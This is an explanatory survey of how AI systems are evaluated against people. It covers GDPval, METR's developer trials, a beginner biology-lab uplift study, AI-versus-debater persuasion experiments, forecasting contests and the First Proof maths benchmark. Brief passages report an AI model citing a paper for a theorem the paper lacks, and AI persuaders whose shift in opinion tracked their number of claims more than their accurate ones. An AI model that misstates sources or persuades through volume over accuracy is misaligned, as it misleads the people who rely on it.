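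These ratings show how models compare when other models judge them. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version put human experts at about 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. If human work still belonged at 1,000, a rating of 1,866 would imply an expected score of 99% against professionals. Only human experts could confirm that, and the Remote Labor Index's results with an automated judge are a good reason to doubt it.

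### Why the two tests seem to disagree

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but an automation rate of only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A stricter pass mark on the Remote Labor Index explains little of this gap, because work slightly worse than the professional's loses on GDPval but can pass on the Remote Labor Index if a client would still accept it. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar".

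The difference in tasks matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets or presentations, and graders judged 89% of the briefs well specified. When OpenAI cut the briefs to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index, such as animation and 3D design, require a system to look at or listen to its own work and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues also left out the content-writing category because AI could already do many of its projects. This makes the index more useful for tracking progress, but AI scores lower on it than it would on freelance work as a whole.

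GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index stays level or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. The evidence therefore doesn't support the Index's longer projects as the explanation for the difference between the two results.

A high win rate also saves less work than it seems to. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs if they try the model once and redo the job whenever its work isn't good enough:

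expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5, that is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without it. Although GPT-5 drafts 90 times as fast as a person, using it makes the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. The estimate is pessimistic in one way, since a professional can often repair a weak draft without starting again.

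Different ways of counting partial success can create a similar contrast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. A model that met 65% of the criteria on every task would score zero if a client required all of them.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks, and found that AI had mostly improved gradually and across a broad range of tasks. If the same is true of freelance projects, the automation rate would stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly once much of the work came close to the acceptance standard.

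Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with practical usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, ask colleagues, and deal with changes halfway through.

### Getting considered judgements from experts

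The reliability of a professional's verdict depends on the conditions of the grading. The first step is to screen the graders, who need to know the trade well enough to spot errors such as a misplaced amplifier. A CV alone is weak evidence of that knowledge, so it also helps to give candidates a trial comparison with known faults.

Graders then need written criteria. Mazeika and colleagues revised their criteria and audited the graders until agreement reached at least 85% on a sample of projects. This makes verdicts more consistent, but it may only teach graders to apply the researchers' standard. Asking people who commission such work to judge some of the projects would show whether clients share that standard.

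Graders should see the work in random order, since people can favour whatever appears first or on one side, as Arena's voters did. Mazeika and colleagues randomise the order when graders compare two AI systems. Pay and time limits also need to suit the work. A flat fee per verdict encourages graders to rush, and a 20-minute limit is ample for spotting a corrupted video but may be too short for checking the measurements in a good floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer as AI work improves.

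When graders write down their reasons, readers can check a surprising verdict and see what led to a score. The reasons given on GDPval showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions.

### Polish, length and recognisable style

Formatting can change a model's score even if its knowledge stays the same. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its work, look at its pages as images and avoid wordiness. This removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, so Claude's higher overall score doesn't mean its work contained fewer errors.

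Whether this counts as bias depends on the job. A client pays for the look of a slide deck, but a polished financial forecast with a wrong total is worse than a plain, correct one. Length raises the same problem here as on Arena. Graders could score accuracy and presentation separately before giving an overall verdict. Researchers could also show different graders plain and polished versions of the same content, or short and padded ones, and measure the difference.

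Removing names may not hide which work a machine made. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognises a machine's work may mark it down out of dislike or look harder for faults. Editing out the clues would change the work under test. A simple check is to ask graders, after each verdict, which version they think a machine made, and see whether those who guessed right were harsher on it.

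Remote Labor Index graders know from the start which work came from an AI, and they are trained to spot typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real defects but may also make them stricter with AI than with people. The team could measure this by hiring a second freelancer for some projects and presenting their work to graders as an AI's. If graders rejected much of it, the low automation rates would partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to match the original professional.

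## Randomised trials with people: programming, laboratory work and persuasion

OpenAI used a formula to estimate that professionals work only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. Nobody timed professionals doing the same jobs both ways. A randomised trial makes that comparison. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get an AI system, then compare the results with and without it. The difference is called the uplift.

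Researchers assign AI use at random because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If keen programmers use AI more and would work faster anyway, comparing users with non-users would overstate how much AI speeds up work. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly across the two groups, and researchers can calculate how large an imbalance is likely to remain by chance.

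### Why test people and AI together

A model that answers exam questions well may still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't spot a wrong answer. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, therefore argue for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the designers of such a test have to specify who the person is and what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The team's performance is then

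Y = f(K, L)

where K is the model's computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the model's.

It is useful to score people alone, the model alone, and the two together. Suppose a lawyer alone finds 60% of the errors in a set of contracts, a model alone finds 80%, and the two together find 75%. A trial that only compared lawyers with and without AI would show an uplift of 15 percentage points, but not that the model did better without the lawyer.

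*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, so tests that pit AI against people encourage them to build replacements for people. Such tests also give little credit for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. The paper cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

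Trials with people cost more than static benchmarks because researchers have to get ethical approval and recruit and pay participants. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose three tiers: benchmarks of the model alone for quick screening, simulated users for trying out designs, and real participants for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably lack much of real people's bias, tiredness and variety. The case for measuring uplift doesn't depend on their prediction about how developers will respond to incentives, because anyone deciding whether to give staff an AI tool needs to know what the staff will achieve with it.

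### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

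Developers listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. In one example, a function that splits text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a new sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin toss ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

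Because the developers described each job before the toss, AI couldn't change what counted as a job. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without any more work getting done. The measure here was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, the jobs took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

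The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%. By chance, the jobs with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. The forecasts were good enough for this purpose because jobs the developers expected to take longer generally did, but the developers misjudged the effect of AI. Even after the trial, they believed it had made them 20% faster, so a survey would have found a speed-up instead of the slowdown the trial measured. Experts also wrongly expected a speed-up, with 34 economists predicting that AI would cut the time taken by 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting a cut of 38%.

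Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well, and worked on large, complex projects. The AI was unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that people on a project share. These explanations are tentative, because splitting 246 jobs into smaller groups leaves little data in each. But they suggest that AI could have helped beginners, or people starting a new project, even in early 2025.

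The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers with permission didn't use AI on 16.4% of jobs, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Developers also knew whether they were allowed to use AI, and they reported their own times. When METR analysed how they had spent their time, though, it discarded recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

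### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained why they didn't trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Jobs took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

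The larger problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers relied on AI agents by then, and more developers declined to join than before because they would have had to do half their work without AI. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

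For example, suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the jobs where AI helps, the remaining six would take 60 hours without AI, and AI saves five of those. The measured saving would be about 8% instead of 25%. The coin toss still gives a fair comparison for the six jobs, but their average is a poor guide to the whole workload.

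Developers cause a worse problem when they drop jobs after random assignment, because the two groups of jobs are then no longer alike. One developer in METR's trial completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. If developers drop the hardest of these jobs, the remaining ones take less time on average, and the trial underestimates how much AI helps. Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

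METR considers its estimates likely to be too low but can't tell by how much. Paying more might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study would stop them from choosing jobs to suit the condition, but would make refusals more likely. Another option is to give everyone the same job.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that uses the last option. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. They had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measured only how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6 on one task, and METR published it as a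 lightly reviewed note.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A group without AI is easier to recruit if the work is new to everyone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to test whether language models help beginners with practical work that could be misused. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used non-hazardous materials.

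Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They got goals but no instructions, and worked without human help. Two couriers collected samples from both groups and mixed them, so the staff who marked them didn't know which group each sample came from.

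The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed.

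Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest disadvantage as well as a large benefit. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent successes would be, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the next.

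Beginners gained much more on computer-based biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but its interval is for an odds ratio, and the two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. The contrast between the studies suggests that large gains on computer-based tests may not carry over to laboratory work. It doesn't prove that laboratory work is what limits uplift, because the studies used different people and tasks.

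### What a null result leaves open

With only nine successes among 153 people, the laboratory trial could easily have missed a large effect. Suppose two equal groups of 76.5 people each have a true completion rate of 6%. The standard error of the difference between their observed rates is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 76.5 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 76.5) = 0.038

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side, or about 7.5 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, so the interval runs from about −9 to +6. At the upper end, AI would raise completion from 6.6% to nearly 13%. The lower end is impossible, since a rate of 6.6% can't fall by nine points, which is a sign that this simple formula is crude when there are so few successes. Hong and colleagues used a more suitable method for the ratio of the two rates and got an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting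 the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, but both groups did far worse. Given the internet group's actual results, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, which would mean a rise to about 17%.

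The trial would have needed about 385 people in each group, five times as many as it had, to detect a rise from 6% to 12% with the planned 90% power. An easier task would also help, because people who would fail with or without AI provide little information about its effect.

Another option is to measure something more detailed than success or failure. METR needed only 16 developers because each did about 15 jobs, every job gave a time in minutes, and the forecasts removed some of the variation between jobs. The estimate was fairly precise for those developers, but 16 people are a small sample of experienced programmers.

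### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. AI replaced the human persuader instead of assisting one, so the difference between their results isn't strictly uplift. But the experiments assigned persuaders at random and measured an effect on people, which no answer key could supply.

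In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it:

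| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95% intervals for AI's lead extend about 1.5 points either way, so even the smallest lead is well above zero. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They therefore had a much better chance against AI than unmotivated survey workers would have had.

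During coaching, debaters could study their earlier conversations, practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last lead in the table comes from a separate analysis, which put AI's lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0 points. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The study came closest to measuring uplift here, but it compared the same people before and after coaching, without a randomly chosen group that went uncoached.

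The researchers also limited some AI conversations to a debater's pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The slower version tied with the coached debaters, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way, so the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write in the time. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinion more, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims. The link with factual claims is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

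In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

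Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

The format suited AI in several ways. Everyone typed, nobody knew their partner, and participants were paid to keep talking. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A doorstep canvasser doesn't face these restrictions, but the people who answer the door can end the conversation.

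### Deciding in advance what counts

In all three trials, researchers could have looked at many outcomes and reported the most striking. Preregistration limits this because researchers commit publicly to a main outcome and a method of analysis before they see the results.

Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the participants started work. They later changed it, using a different statistical test because so few people had succeeded and lowering the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour AI or the internet.

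Preregistration also helps readers to judge the cell culture result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time. The main outcome was the core sequence, not cell culture, so a benefit for cell culture is a good hypothesis to test in another trial. The same applies to the estimate of 1.42, which came from an analysis that Hong and colleagues planned after seeing the results.

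Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments but not the later survey. Selective reporting is less of a concern for their main finding, because AI outperformed every group of human persuaders on all of the most important outcomes.

### Skill with the tool

Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. In METR's first trial, 93% of the developers had used a chatbot before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR provided. METR gave them basic training. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who already knew it slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Inexperience with Cursor therefore doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, but developers with hundreds of hours of practice might have done better.

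Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, but they may have turned to it more because they were struggling, so this doesn't show that practice is useless.

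Successful users may work with AI differently from others. In *CentaurEval* (2025), which compares people, AI and teams of both on programming problems, 12 of the 15 best performers reported relying on AI for high-level strategy. They might have been better programmers anyway. Researchers could test whether the method helps by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of the AI group. Otherwise, a low uplift could mean that the AI is of little help or that participants used it badly, just as a model's low score could come from bad prompting.

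### Replication after the model has changed

A trial takes months, and AI companies release new models while it runs. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the laboratory trial's 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the group had different models available at the end than at the start. Their paper appeared six months later.

A team that repeats the trial with a newer model can use the same tasks, training and marking, but it will be testing a different treatment. If 30% of its AI group and only 6% of its internet group completed the core sequence, that would show a large uplift from the newer model, but not that Hong and colleagues were wrong about the models of mid-2025. Another null result would not confirm their finding either, unless the new trial were large enough to rule out the effects that theirs could not.

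METR's two trials have the same problem. Developers in the first took 19% longer with AI, while the ten who returned for the second took 18% less time with it. The tools, the pay and the choice of jobs had all changed between the trials, so the second result isn't necessarily a failed replication. The two confidence intervals overlap between 2% and 9% longer, so the figures alone don't establish that the effect of AI changed.

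The group without AI is easier to compare across trials. If a later team recruits similar beginners and 20% of its internet group completes the sequence, its participants, laboratory or marking must differ importantly, or the internet has become more useful for learning the task. The team should find out which before it interprets the uplift. It can also test findings that don't depend on one model, such as whether developers still overestimate how much time AI saves them, or whether AI still loses its advantage over debaters when it has to write at their speed.

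To tell whether results changed because the model is better or because the participants are different, a team needs to test an old model alongside the new one, as METR did in its pilot and as Turing-test researchers can do with ELIZA. The models Hackenburg and colleagues used all run on their makers' own services, so a later team can use them only while the companies keep them available. Including an open-weight model in the next persuasion trial would avoid this problem.

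## Questions answered only after the test: forecasting and sealed problems

A language model cannot have learned an answer in training if nobody knew it then, or if the few people who did kept it secret. Two kinds of test use this to avoid contamination. In a forecasting test, models give probabilities for future events, and the probabilities are later scored against what happened. In a sealed test, the problems already have solutions, but the people who have the solutions don't publish them until the models have answered.

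### Scoring a probability

One event can't show whether a forecast of "80% likely" was right, so evaluators average a score over many events. A standard choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely. If she says 0.8, she scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she says 1.0, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. For any belief q,

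expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the second part, and the first is zero only when she states her real belief. The squaring is essential because if the score were the plain gap between p and o, she would expect 0.32 for saying 0.8 and 0.20 for saying 1.0, so exaggerating would improve her score.

### ForecastBench and its moving set of questions

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that keeps adding new questions and uses only those still unresolved when forecasters submit their probabilities. Many come from public forecasting sites and prediction markets (where people bet on events), including Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions others about the ratings of professional chess players. For such a question, models and people would submit the probability that a player's rating will be above some number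 on a given date, and the rating on that date would settle it. A public leaderboard shows how accurate each forecaster has been.

Forecasters rarely answer the same questions. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the human comparison in ForecastBench used 200 questions, but each person answered a random 20. Random selection stops anyone from choosing easy questions, but some people will still get an easier batch.

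A fair comparison must therefore account for difficulty. Suppose Ann averages 0.10 on questions where the whole field averages 0.08, and Ben averages 0.15 on questions where the field averages 0.20. Ann's raw score is lower, and so better, but she did 0.02 worse than the field while Ben did 0.05 better. This correction requires forecasters to have answered enough of the same questions to estimate each question's difficulty, much as the Bradley–Terry model requires players to have opponents in common.

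### Catching up with superforecasters

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, beat every language model in the first ForecastBench results. They were still ahead in February 2026. That month, Metaculus (2026) launched its own benchmark, FutureEval, and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Parity came sooner on ForecastBench, which is run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means "statistically indistinguishable". As in a small Turing test, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that there is none.

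The strongest forecasting systems are specialised ones that companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen make by building harnesses around language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the plain models about six months behind. FutureEval tests the two separately, running the major models with one standard prompt and holding tournaments for developers' own systems.

The choice of questions limits what a good score means. The Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies often need answers to such questions, and skill at predicting chess ratings or podcast rankings, which also appear in these benchmarks, may not carry over to them.

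### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had made predictions on questions due to resolve by September, and the human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points.

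Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives examples of the questions, including whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the MV Hondius and what the price of Brent crude oil would be. Scores depended on how far entrants' forecasts were from the actual answers.

Finishing places show the order of the entrants but not how far apart their scores were. With hundreds of competitors, the winner probably had some luck, just as the top-ranked of 27 equally good models on Arena looks stronger than it is. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one in first place, and Preseen had already come third in the spring. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, still describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

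### How many questions a lead needs

Suppose every event in a test has an 80% chance of happening. Forecaster A says 80% each time and forecaster B says 90%, so A's expected Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.17. On any one question, A scores 0.03 worse than B if the event happens and 0.17 better if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.08, so after n independent questions the standard error of A's average lead is 0.08/√n.

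With about 250 questions, a lead of 0.01 equals 1.96 standard errors, so A's lead would be statistically significant in only about half of all tests. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 500 questions. If B's forecasts were off by 5 percentage points instead of 10, an 80% chance would take about 2,000 questions.

Published comparisons with people have used fewer questions. *AIA Forecaster* reports only 48 questions for comparing language models with people in the Metaculus series, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes a match of around 100 questions between a team of leading AI systems and about ten experts. With 48 questions, A would finish behind B about one time in five.

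Related questions make matters worse. A war in the Middle East could decide questions about oil prices, shipping and inflation at once, so a forecaster who is right about the war collects several good scores for one good judgement. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 500 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 135 independent questions. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by drawing questions from many unrelated subjects, and can account for it by treating each group as a unit when they calculate the margin of error.

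### Copied prices and leaked outcomes

If a question comes from a prediction market, a model with web access can copy the current market price and score about as well as the market without doing any forecasting. Evaluators can detect this by scoring the market price as a separate entrant and examining the questions where the model's forecast differed from it.

Betting is a stricter check, because a system that copies prices cannot beat them. FutureSearch, the fifth-placed entrant in the Cup, bets where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's prices. Its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though luck probably helped here too.

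A forecast about next year can't be scored until then, when companies will have replaced many of today's models, so tests tend to use events a few weeks or months away. Models that forecast well at that range may not do so further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

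Developers can avoid the wait by testing on past events. They give a system only information from before the event, score its forecast, change the instructions and try again. This is useful for improving a system but risky as an evaluation, because the outcome can leak. The model may have read about the event in training, or an old web page may contain a later correction or a link to newer stories. Repeated tuning can also fit the system to the particular events tested. Using questions that are still open when the system answers avoids all three problems.

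### First Proof and its encrypted answers

Mathematicians can create a similar secret by solving a problem and withholding the solution. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each, and none had appeared online or in a talk. They encrypted the proofs on 5 February and released them on 13 February. In between, anyone could test any AI system on the questions.

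Keeping the answers secret was harder than expected. A short sketch of the first proof had been on its author's website for some time, and OpenAI's model cited it as if it were a full proof. An AI system found a better method for the tenth question than the author's, and she then discovered that the method's main idea was already in a paper online.

Published work can also help a system when the exact answer is secret. For the second batch, in June 2026, Richard Schwartz adapted a theorem he had published about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new question replaced paper with triangles that stretch and shrink, so a system couldn't simply quote the theorem. Three of the four systems tested solved it, all by translating his old proof, and two reused its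 labels without citing the paper. Schwartz had written in advance that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed", so readers could see that these solutions fell short of that standard.

### Thirty referees and ten problems

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) turned the experiment into a formal benchmark. The organisers ran every system themselves, on the same kind of cloud computer, with 24 hours and no human help. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses whose code they could publish.

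Before the test, the organisers tried candidate problems on several leading models, through a service that stores no data. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final test. A score therefore measures how well a system does on problems that slightly weaker or less well-equipped systems failed, not on mathematical research in general.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, two or three to each. Animal names such as Ocelot and Badger hid which system wrote each proof, but the referees knew that an AI had written it. The editors then gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked themselves whether they would trust an expert's repair without checking it.

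| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven problems. One, on random processes, had taken its authors four to five weeks, and ProofCouncil solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one geometry problem. OpenAI's model appeared to, but it relied on a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, and the paper it cited contains no such theorem.

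Technical faults affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because OpenAI's service kept returning errors, and timeouts disrupted parts of Momus's run. Each system had only one attempt per problem, so no other attempts could offset these faults.

### The third batch

The third batch followed in October, with new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and Astra alone solved seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). The organisation says each solved two more than in June. However, ProofCouncil's June verdicts add up to six solved problems, so its gain is three, or two if it is credited with the June problem it lost to the service errors.

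Each solution was now scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, so that submitting nothing would be better than submitting a wrong proof. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved only four, although it was also built on Astra, so a harness does not always improve on its model alone. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none at a cost of about $2,000.

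Ten problems are enough to show that a system that solves nine is better than one that solves none, but not that it is better than one that solves seven. Suppose ProofCouncil solved every problem that Astra did and two more. When two equally good systems get different results on two problems, there is a 50% chance that the same system solved both. The improvement since June is also hard to interpret, because the problems, the models and the scoring all changed.

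### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems a year, each worth seven points for a full proof. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced scores of 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

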